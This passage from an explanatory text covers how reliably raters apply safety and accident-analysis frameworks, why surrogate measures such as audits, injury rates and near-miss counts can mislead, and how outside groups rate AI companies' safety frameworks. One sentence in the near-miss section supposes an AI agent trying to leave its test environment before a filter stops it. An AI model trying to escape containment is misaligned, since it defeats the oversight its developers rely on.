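Agreement has risen to 0.90. But pₑ is now 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and

κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

Kappa falls because two people who nearly always say yes will agree on most incidents whether or not they read the files. Chance accounts for 82 of the 90 agreements, so the raters agreed on only 8 more incidents than chance predicts, out of a possible 18. In the balanced set, they agreed on 30 more than chance predicts, out of a possible 50. The raters often disagreed about which incidents deserved a no. Each said no ten times, but they chose the same incident only five times. A rater who wrote yes on every file without opening it would also agree with Rater 1 on 90 of the 100 incidents, but kappa would be 0.

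One objection to kappa is that raters score lower when the set of cases is lopsided, even though they did not choose the cases. *Getting the whole story*, a study of patient complaints and staff reports about unsafe care, uses an alternative called Gwet's AC1 for this reason. AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently, as 2q(1 − q) for two categories, where q is the average share of yes answers. The balanced set still scores 0.60. In the lopsided set, the chance term drops to 0.18 and AC1 is 0.88. The lopsided ratings therefore score lower than the balanced ones on kappa but much higher on AC1. The table itself is a better guide than either coefficient to how well the raters pick out the rare cases.

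Labels such as "substantial" and "moderate" for kappa values are conventions. In *Coding Human Factors Observations in Surgery*, Cohen, Wiegmann and colleagues had three trained analysts sort observations from heart operations, and described kappas of 0.635 and 0.642 as substantial reliability. *Development and validation of a novel tool for identification and categorization*, a study of errors behind deaths after surgery, labels a kappa of 0.79 "moderate". The higher kappa has the weaker label because the two studies use different cut-offs, and neither set of cut-offs depends on how the ratings will be used. A kappa of 0.64 may be high enough for choosing training topics but far too low for deciding which company to fine.

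With only 100 incidents, a difference of 0.16 between two kappas can easily be due to chance. The 95% interval is about 0.44 to 0.76 for the balanced set's kappa of 0.60, and about 0.16 to 0.73 for the lopsided set's kappa of 0.44. The second interval is wider because that kappa depends heavily on a handful of "no" answers.

### When some disagreements are worse than others

Many frameworks use scores instead of yes-or-no answers, and a score of 2 against a 3 is a smaller disagreement than a 0 against a 3. Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a penalty that depends on the distance between the scores:

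weighted κ = 1 − (average penalty observed) / (average penalty expected by chance)

With linear weights, the penalty equals the distance, so the penalty for a gap of two steps is 2. With quadratic weights, it equals the distance squared, so the penalty for the same gap is 4. If the penalty is 1 for every disagreement, the formula gives ordinary kappa.

*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) describes a method in which an assessor inspects the files of an AI project and scores its security controls, such as access limits and vulnerability scanning, from 0 to 3. A program then works out how feasible each known type of attack would be. Two assessors separately scored 15 controls in each of two open-source projects, for 30 pairs of scores. They gave the same score 18 times (60%), differed by one step 11 times and by two steps once.

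| Penalty | Observed average | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for any disagreement | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Linear | 0.43 | 1.04 | 0.58 |
| Quadratic | 0.50 | 1.84 | 0.73 |

The same 30 pairs give an unweighted kappa of 0.41 and weighted kappas of 0.58 and 0.73. The weighted figures are higher because nearly all the assessors' disagreements were small, while random scores would often differ by two or three steps. Huang and colleagues report all three figures and describe the weighted ones as moderate to substantial agreement.

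The right penalty for a disagreement depends on how the scores are used. A one-step difference can matter a good deal here, because the program rates an attack as most feasible if any core defence against it scores 0. Seven of the 12 disagreements were between a 0 and a higher score. These included the only two-step disagreement, in which one assessor found no vulnerability scanning in a project and the other gave it a 2. Huang and colleagues argue that one-step differences are unlikely to dominate the results. Running the program on each assessor's scores and comparing the outputs would test this.

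Thirty pairs is also a small sample. The 95% interval around the unweighted value of 0.41 runs from about 0.16 to 0.66. Exact agreement was 11 out of 15 in one project and 7 out of 15 in the other. With only two assessors, nobody can tell whether one of them is unusual.

The comparison was still useful because it showed where the scoring rules were unclear. The assessors tended to disagree when a project's documents described a practice but no file proved that it was in force. Huang and colleagues settled the doubtful cases by keeping the lower score, which gives a definite figure but does not make the original assessments more consistent.

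Huang and colleagues also proved mathematically that their program behaves sensibly, for example that strengthening a control never makes an attack more feasible. All 302 of these checks passed. The proofs take the scores as given, so they do not help with the 12 disagreements. Huang and colleagues make no claims about outcomes, and they state plainly that the framework does not predict incident rates.

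Studies with more than two raters, or with gaps where a rater skipped a case, often use Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Here Dₒ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same case, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole pool, regardless of who gave them. As with weighted kappa, the analyst chooses how to measure the size of a disagreement.

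Pooling the ratings changes the result when one rater is stricter than another. Suppose that in all 20 disagreements in the balanced set, Rater 1 said yes and Rater 2 said no. Rater 1 then said yes 60 times and Rater 2 said yes 40 times. Kappa rises slightly, from 0.60 to 0.62, because raters who say yes at different rates would agree less often by chance. Alpha stays at 0.60, because the pool still holds 100 yes answers and 100 no answers. Neither coefficient shows that one rater is consistently stricter.

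### Agreeing on the wrong answer

Validity is whether a score or category measures what it is said to measure, which is separate from whether raters agree on it. Two clerks who sort 1,000 pilots by star sign will agree on every pilot, because they only have to look up birth dates. Their kappa is 1, but knowing a pilot's star sign doesn't help predict crashes.

A serious framework can have the same gap between agreement and validity. Ruan (2026), in *Governance by Design*, scores an online network of AI agents on 64 yes-or-no questions and finds that it has at most 19% of the functions it needs. The questions come from the sociologist Talcott Parsons's theory of what every lasting society requires. If a second reader gave the same 64 answers, we would know that the questions are clear, but not whether a network of AI agents fails without these functions, because that depends on the theory.

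Agreement between raters reveals little about their accuracy. In the balanced set, the raters disagree on 20 incidents. If each incident has one right answer, exactly one rater is wrong on each of those 20, so the raters make at least 10 errors each on average. But both could be right or both wrong on all 80 incidents where they agree, so their average accuracy could be anywhere from 10% to 90%.

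To infer accuracy from agreement, we have to assume that the raters make their mistakes independently. Under this assumption, two raters who are each right 89% of the time will agree on about 80% of cases. High agreement is then good evidence of accuracy, because independent mistakes would rarely coincide so often.

Raters usually share a manual and a training course, and either can contain an error. Suppose that, under a hospital's manual, raters must record "staff error" whenever a nurse was the last person to adjust a drug pump. In 30 of 100 such incidents, the real cause was a confusing display. Two careful raters who follow the manual will agree on all 100 incidents and be wrong about the same 30. Hindsight bias also causes shared errors, since it affects everyone who knows how a case ended.

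More raters are a remedy only if their errors differ. If the errors of any two raters have a correlation of ρ, the average of n ratings is worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ratings. With a correlation of 0.6, five raters are worth about 1.5 independent ones, and a thousand would be worth less than 1.7.

This matters for frameworks that use language models as raters, because models trained on much of the same text are likely to share some mistakes, particularly if the same company built them. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) describes several checks of this kind. The paper presents a benchmark for computer simulations of AI policy, and its appendices document an earlier system that analysed 57 governance cases, from nuclear smuggling to the release of AI models. The system describes each case as a chain of events and assigns it one of seven pathways to failure, such as an enforcement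 gap. It also identifies a bottleneck, the weak point that, if fixed, would have stopped the chain of events.

In one test, Le and colleagues examined how reading the coders' reasoning affects a rater. They asked a language model to try to refute each link in each chain. The model accepted the link from pathway to bottleneck in 16% of cases when it saw only the chain, and in 65% when it also saw the coding manual's justification and a stated alternative. The number of chains in which it accepted every link rose from none to 27, although the facts of the cases were the same. Le and colleagues rightly say that the higher figures are not independent evidence.

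After one of Anthropic's Claude models had coded the chains, Le and colleagues removed the justifications and gave the coded chains to a different Claude model. It chose the same pathway in 81% of cases and the same bottleneck in 77%. Comparisons with evidence from outside the project showed less agreement. For 26 reported AI incidents, the bottleneck chosen with the manual matched one inferred from separately recorded features of the incident only 19% of the time. Le and colleagues think this comparison may be unfair to the manual, because the manual is used to identify what would have prevented the harm, while companies' responses to incidents come afterwards. Even so, 77% agreement between two related models is weak evidence that the bottlenecks are correct.

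Le and colleagues also had a language model label all 57 cases blind. They report an accuracy of 0.56 on the pathway, measured against their own labels, and a kappa of 0.32. These two figures do not fit together. The most common pathway covers 11 of the 57 cases, so chance agreement cannot exceed 11/57, or 0.19. An agreement of 0.56 would then give a kappa of at least

(0.56 − 0.19) / (1 − 0.19) ≈ 0.46

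One of the figures must come from a different way of counting matches. By either figure, the labeller did better than chance, but its labels differed from the original coders' labels in a large share of cases.

The most informative check compared labels with the findings of official inquiries, which the coders had no part in. Le and colleagues took 11 failures for which an inquiry had named the control that failed. A language model given neutral facts, without the inquiry's conclusion, picked the same control in 8. The project's own hand-coded labels covered 8 of the 11 failures and matched the inquiry in 4.

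The model seems to have done much better than the people, but three of its successes were on cases that the people had not coded: the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, Australia's Robodebt scheme and the British Post Office's Horizon software. On the eight cases that both had coded, the model agreed with the inquiry on five and the people on four. The model's training data may also have included accounts of such famous cases, including the inquiries' conclusions.

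An inquiry's findings are a better standard than a second coder's judgment, but they aren't definitive. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, the inquiry stressed weak enforcement by regulators, while the project's coders had recorded a lack of resilience. Both probably contributed to the accident, but a system that allows only one label per case counts this difference in emphasis as an error.

The highest kappa in the paper, 0.93, provides the least evidence. It measures agreement between the bottlenecks that a simulation found in 17 cases and the coded ones. The simulation starts from factors derived from the coding, so it should recover the coded answer. Le and colleagues describe the result as a test that the software works as intended, not as evidence that it would succeed on new cases.

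### How reliably people code accidents

Of the accident-coding methods covered here, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) has the longest record of tests of agreement between raters. It sorts causes into four levels: unsafe acts by front-line workers, the conditions that led to those acts, unsafe supervision, and organisational influences. Together, the levels contain 18 or 19 categories, depending on the version.

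Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell (2015), in *Evaluating the reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, reviewed 14 papers published from 2001 to 2014 and found that most reported acceptable reliability. Agreement was higher when raters had more training, samples were larger and users made fewer changes to the original categories. Wiegmann and Shappell invented HFACS, so they had an interest in finding it reliable.

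Burnham, who worked at the US Air Force Safety Center but was giving a personal view, replied in a letter that the studies so far were not enough to show that the method was reliable. The Air Force had stopped coding its less serious ground accidents (Classes C and D) from October 2015 because the Defense Department's version of HFACS was unreliable. This does not necessarily contradict the review, since the military version differs from the original and the review found that such changes lower agreement. But an organisation that adapts the categories to its own work may not be able to rely on the published figures.

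The largest test in this group also shows how a study's design can help raters agree. Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016), in *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, recruited 125 safety professionals from two-day training workshops. The participants classified 95 causes from real accidents, five for each of 19 categories, and the researchers concluded that HFACS is reliable. But the participants had all just taken the same kind of course, and someone else had already identified the causes. An investigator with a 200-page report first has to decide which sentences describe causes, and two investigators may differ on that even if they would classify any given cause identically.

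Some researchers have raters settle their disagreements before using the results. In *A novel framework for human factors analysis and classification system*, two experts who had trained together coded 180 hospital investigations separately, then discussed every difference until they agreed, and a third expert reviewed the outcome. Discussion can catch careless mistakes, but it also guarantees agreement, so only the codes from before the discussion can show how reliable the method is. The final codes may be one expert's opinion if that expert is senior to the other or more stubborn.

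Agreement also tends to fall as categories become more specific. In *Getting the whole story*, two coders reached an AC1 of 0.69 when they sorted patients' reports into broad domains and 0.55 when they sorted them into particular problems. A designer could therefore raise agreement by merging categories, but a category as broad as "management problem" would not help anyone decide what to fix.

Coders normally work from an investigator's report, not from the accident itself. In *Assessing the impact of human error factors on railway accident severity*, a study of Korean rail accidents, coders mark a category as present when the report explicitly names it as a cause or contributing factor. Clear rules like this make it easier for coders to agree. But if an investigator never asked about maintenance, every coder will mark it as absent, even if it contributed to the accident.

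Kappa works less well for AcciMap and STAMP, two methods that treat an accident as the product of a whole system. An analyst using AcciMap draws a diagram with arrows linking causes at every level, from equipment and staff up to government. An analyst using STAMP maps the controls that should have kept the system safe and looks for those that failed. Neither method limits the analyst to a fixed list of causes, so nobody can count the causes that two analysts both left out, a number needed to calculate kappa.

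Suppose one analyst finds 20 causes, another finds 25, and 15 appear on both lists. Together the lists contain 30 different causes, half of them shared. To calculate kappa, we also need the number of causes that both analysts considered and rejected.

| Possible causes | Causes neither analyst listed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 70 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 970 | 0.66 |

Because the analysts did the same work in every row, researchers usually measure the overlap between the lists or compare each list with a reference list and count the hits, misses and false alarms.

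Filho, Jun and Waterson used overlap to compare four studies of the sinking of the South Korean ferry Sewol, two of which used AcciMap and two STAMP. The comparison is useful because it includes two studies for each method. If the two AcciMap studies differ from each other as much as they differ from the STAMP studies, then the choice of analyst matters as much as the choice of method, and a difference between one AcciMap study and one STAMP study is weak evidence about either method.

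*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2024) compares three methods: AcciMap, a version of STAMP for analysing accidents, and the newer AcciNet. It measures how far different analysts agree and whether the same analyst reaches the same result twice. *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose* (2021) tests the validity of the same three methods in a separate experiment, by comparing analysts' results with a reference standard. It is sensible to test reliability and validity separately, but they are hard to separate fully. Nobody can look up the true causes of an accident, so any reference standard is itself somebody's analysis, and a high validity score partly means agreement with whoever wrote it.

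### What agreement is good for

High agreement between independent raters is evidence that people can apply a framework's categories reproducibly. An outcome study needs this because errors in classifying incidents make real differences look smaller. Suppose poor supervision contributes to 60% of incidents under framework B and 40% under framework A. If the raters have a kappa of 0.60 and make independent errors at the same rate in both directions, each rater misclassifies about 11% of incidents. Each will then record about 58% and 42%, so a true difference of 20 points looks like one of about 15. In this balanced case, the difference is multiplied by the square root of kappa, and the study needs 1/κ times as many incidents to detect it, or about 1.7 times as many. With a kappa of 0.20 it would need five times as many, but for rare catastrophes there are no extra incidents to study.

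Consistent differences between raters are a bigger problem than random errors because a larger study does not reduce them. The stricter rater from earlier says yes to 60 incidents where a colleague says yes to 40. If one codes the incidents under framework A and the other codes those under framework B, the study will show a 20-point difference between two identical frameworks, even though the raters' kappa is a respectable 0.62. The same people should code the incidents from both frameworks, in mixed order and without knowing which framework each incident came from.

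Agreement between raters does not show that acting on the categories prevents failures. *Development of effective human factors interventions for aviation safety management* describes the theory behind HFACS, which is that correcting a condition at any level breaks the sequence and prevents the accident. Raters could agree perfectly that poor supervision contributed to a crash, and the theory would still be wrong if the crash could have happened another way. To test the theory, somebody would have to improve supervision and see whether the number of accidents falls.

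Higher agreement does not make one framework better than another. Two inspectors will nearly always agree on whether a ward has a fire extinguisher, but will often disagree on whether the night staff could get every patient out in time. A framework built from questions about extinguishers will have the higher kappa, but the question about night staff may matter more to whether patients survive a fire. If designers compete on agreement, they have a reason to drop questions that are hard to judge.

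Low agreement, however, can rule out some claims. The two security assessors gave different scores to 12 of 30 controls. If the scoring rules allow only one right answer, at least one assessor was wrong each time, so at least 12 of their 60 scores, or one in five, were wrong. A single assessor's score is therefore not reliable enough to treat as a fact about the project, or to rank two projects whose scores differ by less than two assessors' scores for the same project would. If one analyst finds that a framework addresses 80% of past failures and another finds 50% from the same files, neither figure is safe to quote alone.

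Low agreement does not show that a framework fails to prevent accidents. The framework may not be the cause of the disagreement, because raters also disagree when case files contain too little information. Averaging several raters' scores can improve reliability if their errors are independent. When single ratings have a reliability of 0.40, the average of four has a reliability of about 0.73. An organisation that cannot rewrite a difficult question can therefore sometimes pay for more people to answer it.

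## Audit scores, ratings and near misses as substitutes for outcomes

An airline can report a new audit score every quarter, but it may go decades without a fatal accident whether its rules are good or bad. Managers and regulators therefore judge frameworks by surrogates, measures that are easier to observe than the failures they replace. These include audit scores, near-miss counts, everyday injury rates and the published ratings of AI companies' frameworks. Raters may agree closely on a score, but it is useful for comparing frameworks only if it also tracks the failures. Medicine has long used surrogates, including one that proved badly misleading.

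### A treatment that improved the surrogate

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. By the 1980s cardiologists knew that survivors with many extra beats died more often than those with few, and they had drugs that suppressed the beats. Many doctors prescribed the drugs because they expected fewer extra beats to mean fewer deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, whose main results Echt and colleagues published in 1991, tested that assumption.

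The researchers first gave each patient a drug and checked that it suppressed the extra beats. They randomized only the patients in whom it did, so treatment had already succeeded on the surrogate in everyone who took part. They then randomly assigned these patients to either a drug (encainide or flecainide) or a placebo. These were the results after an average of ten months.

| | Drug | Placebo |
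|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

Patients on the drugs died at more than twice the rate of patients on the placebo. The usual explanation is that the drugs suppressed harmless extra beats while making a damaged heart more prone to a fatal rhythm. The correlation between extra beats and death that had persuaded doctors was real, probably because scarred heart muscle causes both, but suppressing the beats did not remove the scar.

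### What a surrogate has to predict

To stand in for failures, a surrogate has to meet a demanding condition: the framework's effect on the surrogate must predict its effect on failures. Write ΔS for the first effect and ΔF for the second. Then

ΔF = b × ΔS + d

where b is the change in failures that comes with each point of improvement in the surrogate, and d is whatever the framework does to failures by other routes. The heart drugs improved S, but their d was large and harmful. An audit score is a good surrogate if b is known and d is close to zero for every framework in the comparison.

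A correlation between scores and failures doesn't provide either number. In a hypothetical industry, half the chemical plants have diligent managers and half have careless ones.

| | Audit score | Yearly chance of a serious leak |
|---|---|---|
| Diligent managers | 80 | 2% |
| Careless managers | 40 | 6% |

Scores and leaks correlate perfectly here. Now a careless plant hires a consultant, who writes all the procedures the auditors found missing. Its score rises to 80, and the correlation predicts that its chance of a leak will fall to 2%. But nobody at the plant reads the procedures, so the chance stays at 6%. Once every careless plant has hired the same consultant, all the plants score 80 and the score no longer predicts which ones are more likely to leak.

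Estimating b and d requires measuring both effects in a set of comparisons. Medical statisticians collect many trials of similar drugs and plot each drug's effect on the surrogate against its effect on deaths. If the points lie close to a line, the surrogate result for the next drug of that kind is a fair forecast of its effect on deaths. Hospital researchers could do the same for hand-washing and infections, because infections are common. For rare catastrophes, each point would need a trial lasting decades or centuries, and anyone who had those trials could compare the frameworks' outcomes directly.

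### Whether audits predict accidents

*Measures of Safety Management Performance and Attitudes to Safety at Major Hazard Sites* (Hurst, 1996) describes a study of six sites in four European countries. The researchers used an audit to score each site's system for managing process safety and a questionnaire to measure attitudes to safety. They then looked for correlations between these results and the sites' accident data.

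Thomas, whose review of safety management systems included this study, reports that the audit could not predict injuries that led to time off work or losses of containment, which are leaks of dangerous material. Rosenthal, Kleindorfer and Elliott (2006), in *Predicting and Confirming the Effectiveness of Systems for Managing Low-Probability Chemical Process Risks*, also report that the study found no robust correlation with either measure. But they add that Hurst's team considered the injury and leak data from the six sites poor, and claimed strong support for the attitude questionnaire as a predictor of process safety.

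The study was too small to show that the audit fails to predict leaks. With six sites, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to pass the usual significance test. If the true correlation were 0.6, which would make the audit quite useful, the study would have had about a one in five chance of detecting it. There would also have been very few leaks to predict. Rosenthal and colleagues cite British figures of around 150 reportable incidents a year across about 1,200 major hazard sites, or one per site every eight years. At that rate, six sites would have about four incidents in total over five years.

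The support for the questionnaire calls for the same caution because it comes from the same six sites. Rosenthal and colleagues note that researchers who lack hard accident data often use softer measures, such as accidents that staff report in a survey. They add that firms that volunteer for safety studies may be better than average.

An earlier comparison had a more promising result, but it is weak evidence that management assessments predict major accidents. In *A Comparative Study of the Management Effectiveness of Two Technically Similar Major Hazard Sites*, Williams and Hurst (1992) predicted from an assessment of management that one site would have about twice the major hazard risk of the other. The companies then supplied accident data suggesting that one site was about twice as good as the other at occupational safety, which Williams and Hurst considered broadly in line with their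 prediction. With only two sites, chance alone would put them in the right order half the time, and the data measured occupational safety rather than major hazard risk.

Results can also change from one year to the next. Thomas credits a study of British offshore installations with linking management commitment to fewer accidents. The study covered two years, and Rosenthal and colleagues report the results for each. In the first year, installations with stronger management commitment had a smaller share of workers reporting an accident. In the second year, that link was no longer significant, and stronger commitment was associated with more dangerous occurrences. Higher scores for health and safety auditing were associated with lower official accident rates in both years, although the accident measure was different each time. With so many comparisons, some of these associations may be due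 to chance.

Surveys have a better record with common injuries. Rosenthal and colleagues describe a company whose survey scores at 12 plants had a correlation of −0.87 with injury rates over three years, so plants with better scores tended to have fewer injuries. They also show that chemical accidents are too rare for the same comparison at a handful of plants. The average American site covered by the federal rules on chemical accidents had about three injuries a year, but only one reportable chemical accident in 40 years.

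### Everyday injuries and chemical disasters

If injuries are easy to count and surveys can predict them, injuries might serve as a proxy for disasters. The idea goes back at least to 1931, when H. W. Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, described accidents as a triangle with many near misses at the bottom, fewer minor injuries above them and a few serious injuries at the top. Managers have often inferred that reducing the incidents at the bottom will also reduce those at the top.

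An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005 killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The panel that later reviewed BP's American refineries found that the company had greatly improved its personal injury record and had mistaken this for a sign that its process safety was acceptable.

Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues (2007) checked the idea against data from across the American chemical industry. Their working paper appeared in a journal the next year as *Linking OII and RMP data*. They matched two federal databases to get both everyday injury rates and major accidents at 1,086 facilities from 1996 to 2000. The table gives the average number of work-related injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers per year.

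| Kind of major accident | Facilities that had one | Facilities that had none |
|---|---|---|
| Accident that injured somebody | 3.36 | 3.42 |
| Accident with a death, an evacuation, sheltering indoors, environmental damage or at least $100,000 of property damage | 2.62 | 3.46 |

Facilities with the more serious accidents had everyday injury rates 24% lower than the others. But the type of industry confounds this comparison, because poultry processors have many injuries and relatively small stocks of dangerous chemicals, while petrochemical plants have few injuries and large stocks. To adjust for this, Elliott and colleagues gave each facility a hazard score. For each chemical, they counted how many times its reporting threshold would have to double to reach the amount on site, then added up the counts.

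After the adjustment, neither kind of major accident had a statistically significant link with everyday injuries. Facilities with more than ten injuries per 100 workers seemed to have a higher risk of an accident that injured somebody, but this could easily have been chance.

Thomas summarises the study as finding "no real relationship" between everyday safety and rare catastrophes. Elliott and colleagues say their own study found "only weak evidence" that good everyday safety helps to prevent major accidents. Their wording fits the data better, because only 53 facilities had the more serious kind of accident and the study could have missed a moderate relationship. To give the study an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the two groups' injury rates, the rates would have had to differ by roughly 1.8 per 100 workers, over half the average rate. This is a rough calculation that ignores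 the adjustment for hazard.

The study still weakens the case for ranking frameworks by injury rates. Elliott and colleagues found no support for the idea that a low injury rate is a sufficient sign of low catastrophic risk, and limited support for the idea that it is a necessary one. A low rate is therefore little evidence that a catastrophe is unlikely, though a very high rate may be a warning. Even a strong correlation would not have been enough to justify the ranking, because a measure can reduce injuries without reducing catastrophic risk. A refinery that puts up handrails, for example, will have fewer falls but the same chance of an explosion.

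Regulators have used the management system as a substitute for outcomes. When the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration introduced its process safety rule in 1992, it projected that risk would be 80% lower in the rule's sixth to tenth years. Rosenthal and colleagues cite an analysis of chemical accidents from 1995 to 1999 that found no statistically significant trend. They suspect that many firms' systems are ineffective. This may be true, but they point out that neither the American nor the European rules give inspectors a way to tell an effective system from an ineffective one in advance.

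Rosenthal and colleagues propose using case-control studies, which suit rare events because they start from the accidents, to look for a link between audit or survey scores and accidents. Researchers would compare the scores of facilities that have had a major accident with those of similar facilities that have not. There would be plenty of cases, since 15,430 facilities reported 1,970 accidents over five years. The scores should date from before the accidents, because an auditor who knows about an accident will give the facility a lower score. Such a study could show that a score predicts accidents, but not that raising the score prevents them.

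### What a rise in near-miss reports means

Near misses are closer to catastrophes than slips and falls are, since they are events that could have become a catastrophe. Organisations usually learn of them from staff, so the number on file is

reports = near misses that happened × share that staff report

The number of reported near misses can rise because staff report more of them or because more of them happen, as with recorded hospital infections. In this example, an airline has 20 reports in the year before it adopts a new framework and 30 in the year after. It also has a flight recorder system that detects half of all near misses. The last two columns of the table give two histories that fit the report counts.

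| | Before | After, if flying is safer | After, if flying is more dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near misses that happened | 100 | 60 | 150 |
| Share that staff report | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| Staff reports | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Recorder detections | 50 | 30 | 75 |
| Found by both | 10 | 15 | 15 |

Staff reports rise by half in both histories, so they can't show which one happened. With a second source, the airline can estimate the true number as

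staff reports × recorder detections / found by both

which gives 100, 60 and 150. Biologists count fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking some and seeing how many of the marked fish turn up in a second catch. The method assumes that the two sources find near misses independently. If both mostly find the obvious ones, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low.

Even an accurate count of near misses would still be a surrogate for catastrophes. The expected number of catastrophes is the number of near misses multiplied by the chance that the last defence fails. If an airline has 100 near misses a year and the last defence fails one time in 1,000, it can expect 0.1 catastrophes a year. A new framework might halve the near misses but leave crews so out of practice that the last defence fails one time in 250, which would double the expected catastrophes to 0.2 a year.

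AI companies will have the same trouble with their own near misses, such as a filter stopping an agent from leaving its test environment.

### Scoring what AI companies have written

There are so few outcomes to judge AI companies' frameworks by that outside organisations mostly rate the documents. The most detailed rating comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, which adapt practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process.

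A framework scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention, 25% on one it partly addresses, and 75% on one it addresses well and in substantial detail. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". The researchers then combine the scores, weighting each criterion by how important they think it is and counting the four areas equally.

Anthropic had the highest total score, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, G42 at 24%, Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%. Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18%, xAI and NVIDIA each scored 16%, Magic scored 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The median was 18%. The criteria describe an aspirational standard, and Stelling and colleagues say low scores may be natural in such a young field.

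One researcher first scored three of the areas, and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores for consistency, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. This is a sensible way to catch mistakes, but reviewers who can see the first score are not independent raters, so the procedure cannot produce a kappa. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people could score some passages differently, and they publish the quotations and reasoning behind every score so readers can check them. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third.

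Small gaps between companies' scores mean little, because the ranking can depend on how much each area counts. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI comes mainly from governance, where Anthropic scored 49% and OpenAI 35%. If governance counted for less than about 19% of the total instead of 25%, and the other areas shared the rest equally, OpenAI would be first.

Stelling and colleagues also calculate that a company that adopted its peers' best provision for every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. This is useful evidence that stronger commitments are possible, since some company has already made each one. The figure may be a little high, because the best of 12 scores is more likely to be one that is too high by chance. If 12 frameworks were equally good on a criterion and their scores had random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would be about 16 points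 too high on average.

Stelling and colleagues say that a company that moved from 18% to 54% could see a substantial improvement, "assuming Framework quality correlates with risk reduction". But even with that correlation, the company would not necessarily be safer, as with the chemical plants and their consultant. It would be safer only if rewriting the document changed what the company does and those changes reduced risk.

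They acknowledge that the scores cover written commitments, not conduct, so a careful company that publishes little may score below a careless one that publishes a lot. xAI, for example, had committed to share evaluation results but released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which companies usually report them. The researchers also acknowledge that the criteria mostly measure whether a framework has a given process, not how good the process is. A company can score well for setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities even if it sets them too high to catch anything in time.

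### Grades from a panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers conduct as well as documents. Its Summer 2026 edition graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. The institute collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a survey, which five answered.

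Seven experts then gave letter grades. Each expert graded only the areas that matched their expertise and decided how much each indicator within an area should count. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averaged the experts' grades to get a company's grade in each area and averaged the six areas to get an overall grade.

| Company | Framework score, Stelling and colleagues | Framework grade, Future of Life Institute | Overall grade, Future of Life Institute |
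|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | – | D- | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | D- | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | 16% | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | – | F | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | – | F | F (0.33) |

(OpenAI's overall grade is a C in the index's main table but a C+ in the text of its results. A score of 2.28 falls just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+.)

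The two framework ratings rank the five companies they share in almost the same order, with only Google DeepMind and Meta trading places. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the institute took its framework indicators from SaferAI and gave its experts evidence that SaferAI had supplied. The experts did their own grading, but any important question SaferAI left out was probably missing from both ratings. AI Lab Watch, a third rating with a wider scope, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their own narrow focus on written commitments, since Meta's framework sets out specific threat scenarios and Google DeepMind's relies more on discretionary wording.

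Averaging also hides how far the experts agreed. A company averages 1.7 if two experts both give it a C-, but also if one gives it a B- and the other a D-. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot measure the agreement themselves.

The overall grade is hard to interpret as a forecast of failures. The current harms area includes reported incidents and safety test results, which are fairly close to outcomes. But the information sharing indicators include whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a halt to superintelligence development. These may reflect a company's attitude, but nobody has shown that they predict fewer accidents.

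Changes in a grade between editions are also hard to interpret. xAI fell from a D to an F in an edition that added two indicators on current harms and one new expert, and xAI did not answer the survey this time. Its practices may have worsened, but the institute also measured them differently.

### Ratings of documents that have since changed

Stelling and colleagues scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy. The third version replaced it in February 2026, so their 34% score describes a policy no longer in force. The Future of Life Institute's evidence is more recent, but it predates Anthropic's July 2026 version and OpenAI's rewrite of its framework.

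The Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with publishing and updating fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Some of these changes came before SaferAI's scoring. For example, the institute lists coverage of manipulation among Google DeepMind's additions, but the version that Stelling and colleagues scored already had it. The institute also finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. A framework can become longer and more detailed while its most important commitment becomes weaker, and whether its score rises or falls depends on how much weight the scorer gives each change.

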